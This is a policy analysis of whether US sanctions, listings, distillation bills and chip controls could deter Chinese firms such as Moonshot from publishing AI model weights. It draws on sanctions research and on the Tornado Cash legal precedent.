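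Moonshot published the weights on Monday 27 July, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026), though reports differ by a day. That Monday, China's Commerce Ministry responded to the American threats by accusing Washington of "AI hegemony" and saying China would take all necessary measures against any action that seriously harmed its interests. The ministry both denied that Chinese firms had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

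### What followed, and what it says about deterrence

The American government's next steps against Moonshot were milder than its language in July. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused Moonshot and five other Chinese developers of distilling on an industrial scale. Their advisory recommended defences for American companies, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, but imposed no penalty. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies in South-East Asia, including a subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List over the risk that they would divert restricted chips. Moonshot was not among them, as Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* shows. As of 3 December, the United States had apparently neither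 sanctioned Moonshot nor put it on the list.

American policy has still hurt Moonshot. The firm reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia after the November rule on remote computing (The Jakarta Post, *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia*, 2026). A person familiar with the company told Reuters that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might slip to about the middle of 2027. But the rule would have applied equally if K3 had stayed closed. It adds the same amount to p and q, so it gives Moonshot no reason to keep K4's weights private, though it may leave the firm with fewer models to publish.

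The July threats had the same defect. Both accusations concerned how Moonshot had made K3, so keeping the weights private would not have answered either. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described the White House as defending open development while accusing Chinese companies of theft. On the stated grounds, p and q were almost equal, and a firm in that position publishes however large the penalty.

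Some officials may privately have wanted to punish Moonshot more severely if it released K3, since release would give everyone any stolen abilities. But none of them appears to have offered to spare the company if it kept the model closed, so the episode can't show whether a threat to punish the release itself, combined with such an offer, would have worked. The timing also doesn't prove that Moonshot dismissed the threat, because the company may have expected sanctions whether or not it released the model.

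The case gives other developers some evidence about American resolve. Officials threatened Moonshot within a week of K3's launch, but more than four months later they had not carried out the threat. A developer could reasonably lower its estimate of p for similar future warnings, though not to zero, because investigations can take longer than four months and the November listings show that Washington will blacklist part of a large Chinese technology company over a different complaint.

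Publication may itself have made punishment less likely. Each American company that builds on a Chinese model has a reason to oppose measures against the model's developer, if only because it wants the next version. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times. A letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That figure seems high, but even a much smaller share of start-ups would be a considerable lobby. A releaser that expects such support can reason that wider adoption of its model lowers its risk of punishment.

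### Retaliation and negotiation

China can retaliate, making punishment even more damaging to the country that imposes it. In June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, to ten American companies. It was responding to an expanded US list of firms with alleged military ties, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). China also produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which is used to make chips, and its export controls on critical minerals helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

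Beijing faces the same problem as the enforcer, however, because once the United States has imposed a sanction, retaliation hurts Chinese exporters and may not get the sanction lifted. After the November computing rule the Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, yet on the 24th it extended its suspension of curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing could still escalate if Washington's next move on chips went further. The prospect of retaliation had not stopped the United States from issuing the rule. By then, the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and a scandal over Huang's alleged links to a Chinese spy had strengthened those who wanted a harder line. The American government's willingness to accept the harm from retaliation can evidently change within a few months.

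The talks between the two countries probably also held Washington back. Analysts warned in July that threats of sanctions could wreck efforts to start a bilateral dialogue on AI safety, CTV News reported. About a week after making his threat, Bessent held a cordial video call with China's vice premier to prepare for President Xi Jinping's September visit (Axios, *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). The administration was still declining to sanction Chinese banks on the eve of the visit, despite its campaign of economic pressure on Iran (Mueller, *Trump skirts last Iran lever ahead of Xi visit*, 2026). It was also expected to hold back new tariffs until after the summit (The Business Times, *US said to hold off on tariffs until after Xi-Trump summit*, 2026). A government that spared Chinese banks for the sake of a summit might well spare an AI company too, though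 none of this proves that diplomacy saved Moonshot.

Negotiation need not weaken deterrence. Officials can use private talks to explain which releases they would punish and to promise not to punish firms that comply. They can also ask Beijing to restrain a developer that would ignore a foreign threat. But deterrence is at risk when officials start trading sanctions on AI firms for minerals or aircraft orders. A firm may then escape punishment because the trade talks went well, or be punished because they collapsed, regardless of what it did with its weights. The more punishment depends on the negotiations, the smaller the difference between a firm's risk of sanctions if it releases its weights and its risk if it doesn't, and the less reason it has to hold back.

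## How often economic sanctions have worked

Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions, among other penalties, in July 2026. Researchers have spent about four decades counting how often sanctions succeed, and in the best-known count about a third did. That count covers disputes between states, mostly over something the target was already doing, so it is a poor guide to whether a threat would stop a company from publishing a model.

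### What a listing does

Most American financial sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The president first declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, then issues an executive order describing the conduct he wants to punish. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) picks out people and companies that fit the description and adds them to its list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list). OFAC can do this without a criminal conviction.

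Americans may not deal with a listed company unless OFAC gives them a licence. They must also block any of its property they hold, which means the company still owns the property but can't sell, move or spend it. The same rules cover any business in which listed parties own at least half, so a listed firm can't avoid them by moving its work to a subsidiary. People who deliberately break the rules risk up to 20 years in prison, and OFAC can fine a company that broke them by accident.

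Secondary sanctions extend the threat to foreigners who have no American connection. For example, the US government can tell a bank in Dubai that it will lose the American bank accounts it needs to make payments in dollars if it keeps serving a listed firm. Many sanctions orders also let OFAC list anyone who gives a listed firm material support.

Suppose OFAC listed a Chinese AI developer with some American shareholders, customers in several countries and rented processors in Malaysia. The shareholders could not sell their shares or invest more. American customers would have to stop paying for the hosted service, as would American companies that paid for a licence to sell access to its models. No American bank could help the developer go public. The Malaysian data centre could legally keep serving the developer if no American owners or staff were involved, but it would risk being listed itself,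 and most such companies would probably drop the customer. OFAC often allows a few weeks for winding down contracts.

These measures could ruin a young company that depends on foreign money and computing power. They would do much less harm to one with Chinese investors, Chinese customers and Huawei processors. They also wouldn't disable copies of a model the firm had already published. Whether OFAC could list the weights themselves is a separate legal question.

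### Counting successes

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg produced the standard count in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007). They studied 174 episodes, nearly all from 1914 to 2000, and split some by phase or goal to get 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on two measures, how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. An observation counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more, so it just qualifies when the government got part of what it wanted (3) with substantial help from sanctions (3).

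| Goal of the sanctions | Observations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Change of regime or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Ending a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening the target's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 70 | 34% |

The political scientist Robert Pape had already criticized an earlier edition, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he accepted only five of the 40, a success rate of less than 5% across all 115 cases. He argued that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were too unclear to judge.

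Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape was asking whether sanctions could achieve a goal without force, whereas she and her colleagues had asked whether sanctions helped, often alongside other measures. Pape's figure is more relevant to an enforcer that can use only sanctions against a releaser. An enforcer that can add rewards or private diplomacy has more reason to use the higher figure, although several of the disputed cases involved troops, which nobody would currently send in response to a release of model weights.

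The later Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi updated in 2014, is much larger, with 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. It includes threats that the sender never carried out, and it records negotiated settlements separately from outright concessions. Counting the settlements as successes raises the success rate considerably. Many of the cases are trade disputes, which Pape would have excluded.

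The Global Sanctions Data Base began with 729 cases in 2020, and its fourth release, from 2025, has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. It was built mainly to measure the effects of sanctions on trade and other economic activity. It covers only sanctions that governments imposed, and its success ratings rest largely on official statements. Governments have an interest in calling their own sanctions successful, so the larger number of cases does not make the database a better measure of whether sanctions work.

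### Threats that never became sanctions

A target that is going to give in is usually better off doing so before sanctions begin. Daniel Drezner developed this point in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), using American threats over trade, labour and environmental rules. Many of the disputes ended at the threat stage, and targets made larger concessions then than after the United States imposed sanctions. A list of imposed sanctions therefore omits many of the successes and is weighted towards targets that resist.

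Threats can also fail without leading to sanctions when the sender is bluffing. The table below shows two invented sets of 100 threats. Anyone who looked only at imposed sanctions would see the same success rate in both.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in to the threat | 40 | 5 |
| Target refuses and the sender does nothing | 30 | 65 |
| Target refuses and the sender imposes sanctions | 30 | 30 |
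| Target gives in after sanctions begin | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate of imposed sanctions | 33% | 33% |
| Success rate of all threats | 50% | 15% |

Drezner's evidence suggests that real disputes, at least of the kinds he studied, were more like the first set. So far, the record of American threats against Chinese AI firms in 2026 looks more like the second set.

A threat to punish the release of open weights can only stop it before publication, so the relevant cases are those in which a government threatened a penalty for something that had not yet happened. Even a perfectly measured success rate for imposed sanctions would not show how often such threats work. Successful threats are hard to count because a firm that quietly drops a plan leaves no record of having been deterred.

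Nuclear weapons are the closest case that researchers have studied. Nicholas Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions since the late 1970s had done little to halt existing nuclear weapons programmes but had deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one. Most of the countries that started programmes anyway had little to lose from sanctions. South Korea yielded to such pressure in 1976, giving up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened its access to finance and nuclear technology.

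The threat of American sanctions did not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear devices in 1998. A 1994 law required the president to impose sanctions on any country that newly tested one, so both governments knew the penalty in advance. India tested in May, and the United States imposed sanctions within days. Pakistan saw this and still held its own tests two weeks after India's. Congress began to loosen the sanctions that summer, partly because American farmers wanted to keep selling wheat to Pakistan, and President Bush lifted most of what remained in 2001. Both governments tested despite a public, automatic penalty because they thought their security was at stake, and Pakistan felt it had to respond to India's tests.

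A model release is rarely so important to a government. But a developer that feared falling behind its rivals might reason as Pakistan did, especially if a rival had just released model weights and received only a modest penalty.

### Scoring a ban on release

None of the datasets contains a threat to sanction a company for publishing an AI model, so none of them gives a success rate for such threats. An analyst who classed a release ban as a modest policy change would start from a success rate of 51%. One who thought the ban's real purpose was to weaken China's military would start from 31%, and one who followed Pape would start below 5%. The historical cases are more useful for identifying which conditions help sanctions succeed than for estimating the chance of success.

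Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions were more likely to succeed when the demand was modest, when the target was on good terms with the sender and when the sanctions did more damage to the target's economy. Drezner explained the second finding in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). A government that expects more disputes with the sender worries that giving in now will weaken it in later ones, so it resists sanctions that would make a friendly government concede. Sanctions are therefore less likely to work against the sender's enemies, which are the countries it most often wants to sanction.

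Studies disagree about whether sanctions work better when more countries take part. Hufbauer and colleagues did not find that wider international cooperation made success more likely, perhaps because governments seek the most help in the hardest cases. Bapat and Morgan (2009), which used the data on both threatened and imposed sanctions, found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones.

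| Condition | China | A small state friendly to the US | A single firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest demand | Only if the ban covers a few dangerous models and not open AI in general | Usually | Yes for one model, no if the firm's business depends on open release |
| Good relations with the sender | No | Yes | Depends mostly on its home government |
| High cost to the target | Low for so large an economy, which can also retaliate | High | High if it needs dollars, foreign chips or foreign customers |
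| Multilateral support | Hard to obtain | Less necessary | Important, because companies in many countries rent out processors |

China is a poor target for sanctions by almost every measure. Sanctions would probably work best against a small friendly state, but few such states have developers that could publish a frontier model. Threatening such a state with sanctions might still be useful if a Chinese or American developer tried to move there for its looser rules.

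A sanction can harm a firm far more than it harms the firm's country. One that hardly affected China could put Moonshot out of business, though Beijing might still not let the firm give in.

Whether other governments would support sanctions against a firm depends partly on the offence. They might help to stop a model that made biological weapons easier to build, but they have less reason to help if the complaint is that a Chinese firm copied an American one. American executives themselves disagree about that complaint. SiliconANGLE reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, found it ironic that AI companies claim fair use of public data for training and then restrict distillation.

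### ZTE, Huawei and Zhipu

The United States has put severe pressure on Chinese technology firms before, mostly through export controls rather than the SDN list. The results varied with what each firm depended on and what the US government asked of it.

ZTE, a maker of phones and telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within four weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. In June it agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow. It also replaced its board and accepted American-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. The department lifted the ban in July but could reimpose it if ZTE broke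 the rules again.

The action against ZTE was an almost complete success for the enforcer. ZTE faced ruin, it could do what the US government asked, and the government let it recover once it had complied. But President Trump had intervened for ZTE in May, saying that he and President Xi were working to get the company back into business. Other Chinese firms could conclude that their treatment would depend on relations between the two leaders as well as on their own behaviour.

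Huawei was larger and better prepared than ZTE. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2019, and in 2020 extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for it with American tools. Huawei sold its budget phone brand, Honor, and lost more than a quarter of its revenue in 2021. But the US government never offered Huawei terms as clear as those it gave ZTE, so Huawei had little choice but to find other suppliers. In August 2023 it launched a phone with an advanced processor made in China, and by 2024 its revenue was close to the 2020 peak.

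Huawei now makes many of the AI chips that could protect other Chinese firms from American pressure. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, puts Huawei's shipments in China at 572,000 AI processors in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He was arguing against new chip controls, which is a reason for some caution about the figure. He compares the controls to a 1998 law he voted for, which put communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American rules.

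Neither ZTE nor Huawei was punished to stop a release of AI weights, and Huawei would probably have tried to make its own chips anyway. Still, the two cases suggest that a threat to cut off a firm is strongest the first time, before that firm and others in its country have prepared. ZTE's collapse in 2018 gave every Chinese technology company a reason to prepare for being cut off.

The closest case is Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military through AI, as Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* notes. Zhipu later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two of the most capable open models of 2026. The listing had nothing to do with open weights, so it isn't a failed attempt to stop a release. But it reduced Washington's leverage, because Zhipu was already on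 the list and would not have got off it by keeping GLM-5.3 private. Washington could still threaten an SDN listing, which is much harsher.

### Bills to punish distillation

In 2026, Congress considered bills that would sanction foreign firms for distillation. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the first, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. As introduced, it would have officials identify and publicly name foreign firms that extract the abilities of closed American models without permission. A committee of officials would vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List, and the president could block the property of any identified firm. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as possible targets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on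 22 April, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS.

In August, four senators from both parties introduced a tougher version, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. The bill would require the Commerce Department to put offenders on the Entity List within 210 days of the law's passage, and would require the president to block their property. He could waive either penalty, for example to spare a company during trade talks, by certifying to Congress that doing so is in the national interest and explaining why in writing.

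The House bill gives firms slightly more reason to change their behaviour, because its vote on the Entity List covers only distillation that happens after the government's first assessment. The Senate version requires a listing for earlier conduct too, so a firm that had already distilled an American model would face the penalty even if it stopped on the day the bill passed, unless it received a waiver.

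Both bills define the offence broadly. A foreign firm could commit it by using fake accounts, evading a ban on Chinese users, or merely breaking terms of service that forbid using a model's outputs to train another. American AI companies write those terms, so they would have a large say in what the government punishes. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the House bill's aim but calls for changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

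Neither bill would penalise a firm for publishing weights, so as deterrents to release they have the same defect as the threats over Kimi K3. Publication might make the copying a little easier to prove, because outsiders could study the weights. But under the bills, investigators would look at evidence such as the volume and timing of queries, and American companies have those records whether or not the weights are published.

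If Chinese firms depend heavily on distillation, the bills could still leave them with weaker models to publish. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one distillation campaign improved a model. Its article recommends starting with the Entity List, then sanctioning the individuals and account brokers involved and stopping American cloud companies from supplying the laboratories. The government would block the laboratories' own property only if they continued the distillation campaigns. At each step it would tell them how to get relief, such as by dismantling their networks of fake accounts. This would improve on the July threats, although a firm could meet all these conditions and still publish its weights.

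The government has meanwhile used an existing law on stolen trade secrets. On 19 October the State Department announced sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, whose founder had taken more than 2,000 pages of AI secrets from Google. It also sanctioned the investment firm MiraclePlus and three affiliates for allegedly financing the company. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denied investing and said it had received no warning. The sanctions may make other investors more careful about stolen documents.

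By 1 December neither distillation bill had become law. Lawmakers were circulating parts of the BLADE Act and several proposals on chip exports for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill not passed by early January will lapse, and the new Democratic majorities would have to reintroduce it.

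## The Tornado Cash sanctions and the listing of software

OFAC, the Treasury office that keeps the SDN sanctions list, normally lists people and companies. On 8 August 2022 it listed Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. OFAC had never before designated a "non-entity software protocol", according to Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022). The case is the closest precedent for sanctioning published weights, because anyone could use the software and nobody could withdraw it.

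### A mixer that nobody could switch off

Tornado Cash ran mainly on Ethereum, a public ledger on which anyone can see every payment. If you know which address belongs to someone, you can read their payment history. Mixers such as Tornado Cash break that trail by pooling many people's money.

Each Tornado Cash pool took deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 or 100 ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency. Users sent each deposit with a scrambled version of a secret number. To withdraw the money, they gave the pool a cryptographic proof that they knew the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one, and the pool paid a new address. If a pool held 1,000 deposits, an observer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing which one matched a withdrawal, so the mixer protected each user better when more people used it. Paying the network's fee from the user's own account could identify the user,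 so third parties called relayers would submit the withdrawal and pay the fee in return for a cut.

The pools were smart contracts, programs stored on the ledger that run automatically when someone sends them money or instructions. The developers, who included Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, launched the mixer in 2019 and could at first change the pools. Judge Willett recounted in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) that they gave up that power in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least 20 of the contracts then became impossible to alter or delete.

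Criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the mixer, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team already under sanctions, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022). The $7 billion seems to have been nearly everything the mixer had handled, and Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, linked about $1.5 billion of it to crime. Treasury said Tornado Cash had repeatedly failed to adopt effective controls against laundering. It imposed the sanctions under a 2015 executive order against people who materially assist serious cyber-attacks from abroad.

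### From listing to delisting

GitHub, the main website for sharing code, removed the Tornado Cash code and suspended the developers' accounts on the day of the listing. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, soon put a copy back online for teaching and research. On 13 September Treasury explained that Americans could copy, publish, discuss and teach the code, but could not use the mixer for transactions without a licence. GitHub restored the code later that month in read-only form.

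Six users of the mixer, led by Joseph Van Loon, sued over the sanctions in Texas in September 2022. One of them, Tyler Almeida, had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine without exposing himself to Russian hackers. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, sued in Florida in October. In November, OFAC replaced its original designation with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and treated Tornado Cash as an organisation whose token holders voted on its affairs.

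Treasury won both cases in the trial courts in 2023. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the Texas decision on 26 November 2024. On 21 March 2025 Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list, saying it did so at its own discretion. The Texas trial court nevertheless declared the listing unlawful in April and barred Treasury from enforcing it. Coin Center's appeal ended in July 2025, when both sides asked the court to vacate the Florida judgment and dismiss the case. The Fifth Circuit's ruling is therefore the only one from an appeals court, and it binds only the federal courts of Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

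### Why the pools were not property

IEEPA lets the president block only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. To list the pools, Treasury had to show that they were property and that Tornado Cash was a foreign person or organisation with an interest in them. The judges decided only whether the pools were property. They did not have to defer to Treasury's reading of the law, because the Supreme Court had ended such deference earlier that year.

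Willett began with the ordinary meaning of "property," which is something a person can own and normally keep others from using. Nobody could keep anyone out of the pools, and their makers could not change or remove them. Even the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money after the listing.

Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that every example the regulations listed was something a person could own. He added that the pools were not contracts, because a contract needs two parties and a user of the pools dealt with no one. He rejected the trial judge's comparison of the pools to a vending machine because a vending machine, unlike the pools, has an owner who can unplug it. He also reasoned that the pools were not a service, because they involved no human effort and were closer to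 a tool that someone uses to provide a service.

The court acknowledged that this left dangerous technology outside the sanctions law and said Congress would have to fix it. The ruling didn't protect contracts that somebody still controls. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warned that developers who keep the power to upgrade their code may bring it back under OFAC's authority.

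### Running a service and writing code

The ruling also left prosecutors largely free to pursue the people behind such software, according to Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit limits OFAC's ability to sanction crypto transactions*. Dutch police had arrested Pertsev within days of the listing. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. In February 2025 the court released him with an electronic tag while he prepared his appeal.

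American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. In August 2025 a jury in Manhattan convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to evade sanctions. Prosecutors asked in March 2026 for an October retrial on those two charges, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. Storm was then on bail and asking the judge to overturn the conviction for lack of evidence. He also argued that the prosecution violated his right to free speech.

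Prosecutors said that Storm and his partners were running a business as well as writing code, because they paid for the website, arranged the relayers and expected to profit. The defence answered that Storm never held users' money and could not stop anyone from using the pools. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent was not a crime. The Dutch judges went further towards holding developers liable for what they design. They held that Pertsev and his partners had built a system that concealed the origin of money with no real barrier to criminals, and could not escape responsibility by making it run on its own.

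Bitcoin Fog was a simpler case because its operator, Roman Sterlingov, took in customers' money himself. He disputed the evidence linking him to the service, but an appeals court upheld his conviction in 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

An AI developer can act as a service operator or as a software publisher. Moonshot runs a service when it sells access to Kimi K3, but when it uploads the weights, it is more like a programmer who publishes code and has no further part in how people use it.

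### What happened to the mixer

Use of Tornado Cash fell by about three-quarters after the listing, although the pools kept working. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared Ethereum records from January 2020 until the listing with records from then until December 2023.

| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before listing | After listing | Fall |
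|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | 76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 163 | 63% |

The project's websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked payments connected with the mixer. But the users who stayed left their money in for longer. After an initial rush to withdraw, the balances of all the pools except the largest rose above their earlier averages, so the remaining users could still hide their deposits among many others. The mixer also attracted new users. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ETH, then worth $63 million, and only 75 of them had made deposits before the listing, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022).

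Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, followed Tornado Cash on three blockchains until June 2025 and found no rebound in the three months after Treasury lifted the sanctions. They put the initial fall at more than 90%, from 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum. That starting figure looks too high, because it would mean more than 500,000 deposits before the listing, and they counted only about 202,000 in the whole period to June 2025. They also reported that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their money within 18 months, but their totals for deposits and withdrawals leave about 148,000 ETH in the pools in June 2025, compared with a little over 200,000 before the listing. The New York Fed's figures are the safer guide to the size of the fall.

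Tornado Cash payments also depended on the companies that keep Ethereum running. Ethermine, which had processed more of these payments than any other mining pool, stopped processing them after the listing. After Ethereum changed its system in September 2022, specialist builders produced most new blocks of transactions and sent them through intermediaries called relays to the validators who add them to the ledger. bloXroute offered a separate "regulated" relay for builders that wanted to comply with sanctions (*SoK*, 2022). At first, relays that promised to comply carried more than 80% of the blocks built this way, according to *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023), though all of them let some sanctioned transactions through.

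Tornado Cash transactions still went through with little delay, because a user needed only one willing builder. In August 2023, the Texas trial court ruled for Treasury. Brownworth and colleagues found that within weeks, builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. By December, Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, was including nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that large builders still accepted. Many builders had apparently been waiting to learn whether the sanctions were lawful. If so, doubt about whether the government could lawfully list a model would also weaken the threat to list it.

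The sanctions seem to have deterred the hackers less than ordinary users. Elliptic reported in March 2024 that the Lazarus Group had returned to Tornado Cash after American authorities seized Sinbad, another mixer it had been using.

### Whether published weights are property

Moonshot has a better claim to own Kimi K3 than anybody had to own the pools, because it publishes the weights under a licence that limits some commercial uses. OFAC's regulations name patents and copyrights as property, and Willett distinguished the pools from them because patents and copyrights have owners. A novelist who can't recall the sold copies of a book still owns its copyright, and Moonshot may likewise still have rights in K3 even though it can't recall the weights.

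It is hard to say what those rights are. American copyright protects works by human authors, and an automated process sets the numbers in a model's weights, so copyright may not cover them. Publishing the weights destroys any claim that they are a trade secret. Without copyright, a licence binds only people who agree to it, and someone who gets the file from a friend may not have agreed. Even if Moonshot owns a copyright, its interest in a copy on an American company's server is slight when the company owes it nothing. Treasury would reply that IEEPA covers "any interest", a phrase courts have read broadly.

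A court might therefore accept the listing of K3 and reject the listing of DeepSeek's R1, which has a looser licence. A developer that gave up every right in its model would be in the strongest position. The least restricted releases would then be the hardest to sanction, which is a poor result for an enforcer worried about misuse. Congress could avoid this by passing a law that covers model weights whether or not anyone owns them.

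### The exemption for informational materials

Since 1988, IEEPA has also barred the president from using it to regulate trade in informational materials, directly or indirectly. The Fifth Circuit did not need to consider this exemption. Because Treasury had read it narrowly, Congress widened it in 1994 to apply "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The law's examples include books, films, compact discs and artworks.

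People publish and copy weights like any other digital work, and the weights store much of what the model learned from text. On this view, an American who downloads K3 is importing information from China. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials when they blocked President Trump's attempt to use the law against TikTok, because his restrictions would have indirectly limited the videos and messages that users shared. Congress later passed a separate law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2025.

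The government could answer that people read books and watch films, whereas they run a model to do work. The law's list of examples doesn't mention software. In 2011 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who had supplied software to Iranian companies. The court accepted OFAC's rule that the exemption protects only finished works that already exist, not work made for a customer. Published weights meet that condition, though a version that Moonshot fine-tuned for an American client would not. Courts also owe OFAC's rule less deference now than in 2011.

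The exemption probably protects a simple download because Congress wrote it broadly, but no court has applied it to a frontier model. It would give less protection to an American company that sent weights abroad, because it excludes some exports that the government controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons. The exemption doesn't apply to the Entity List, which rests on a different law, but that list restricts what Americans send to a listed firm and doesn't cover downloads from it.

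### Listing the developer instead

Listing Moonshot itself would avoid most of the dispute over property. The company is plainly a foreign organisation, and its bank accounts, contracts and licence income are property. Treasury listed Semenov by name in August 2023 and kept him on the list when it removed Tornado Cash.

The exemption would still apply, since it protects the import of information regardless of who publishes it. Americans could not pay Moonshot, but they could probably still download the free weights. If Treasury listed the company expressly for publishing them, Moonshot's American users could argue that Treasury was indirectly regulating information. Treasury would reply that it was penalising the company's conduct, not restricting the file. That argument would be easier to make if Treasury listed the company for theft or for helping hackers, but then the company might be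 sanctioned even if it kept its weights private.

IEEPA would also be of little use against an American developer such as Meta or Nvidia, because it requires a threat from abroad and a foreign interest in the property.

### Where weights differ from a mixer

The 74% fall in Tornado Cash deposits is a poor forecast of how a listing would affect private use of a model. Each user who left the mixer made the rest a little easier to trace, which gave them a reason to leave too. A copy of K3 would work just as well if nobody else were running it.

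Tornado Cash transactions appeared on a public ledger and had to pass through block builders who could refuse them. Someone who runs weights on their own machines leaves no such record and needs nobody's cooperation after the download. Commercial hosts are the closest equivalent to the builders, and many would probably drop a listed developer's model once the law was clear. Hugging Face might remove the files before it knew whether it had to, as GitHub did with the mixer's code. Treasury's September 2022 guidance allowed people to republish the Tornado Cash code but not to use the mixer. The same rule would not help an enforcer with weights, because republishing them spreads the danger.

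## Denying chips and cloud computing

Chip controls apply at the training stage, before a developer has any weights to publish. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### From chip to model

DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, published in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Training would have taken one chip 318 years, but DeepSeek used 2,048 and finished in about two months.

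Very few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Three firms, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the fast memory that the chips need. Other companies build the chips into servers, which data centre operators use or rent out. An enforcer that controls any one of these steps can hold up all the later ones, and firms cannot get around it by downloading chips as they can model weights.

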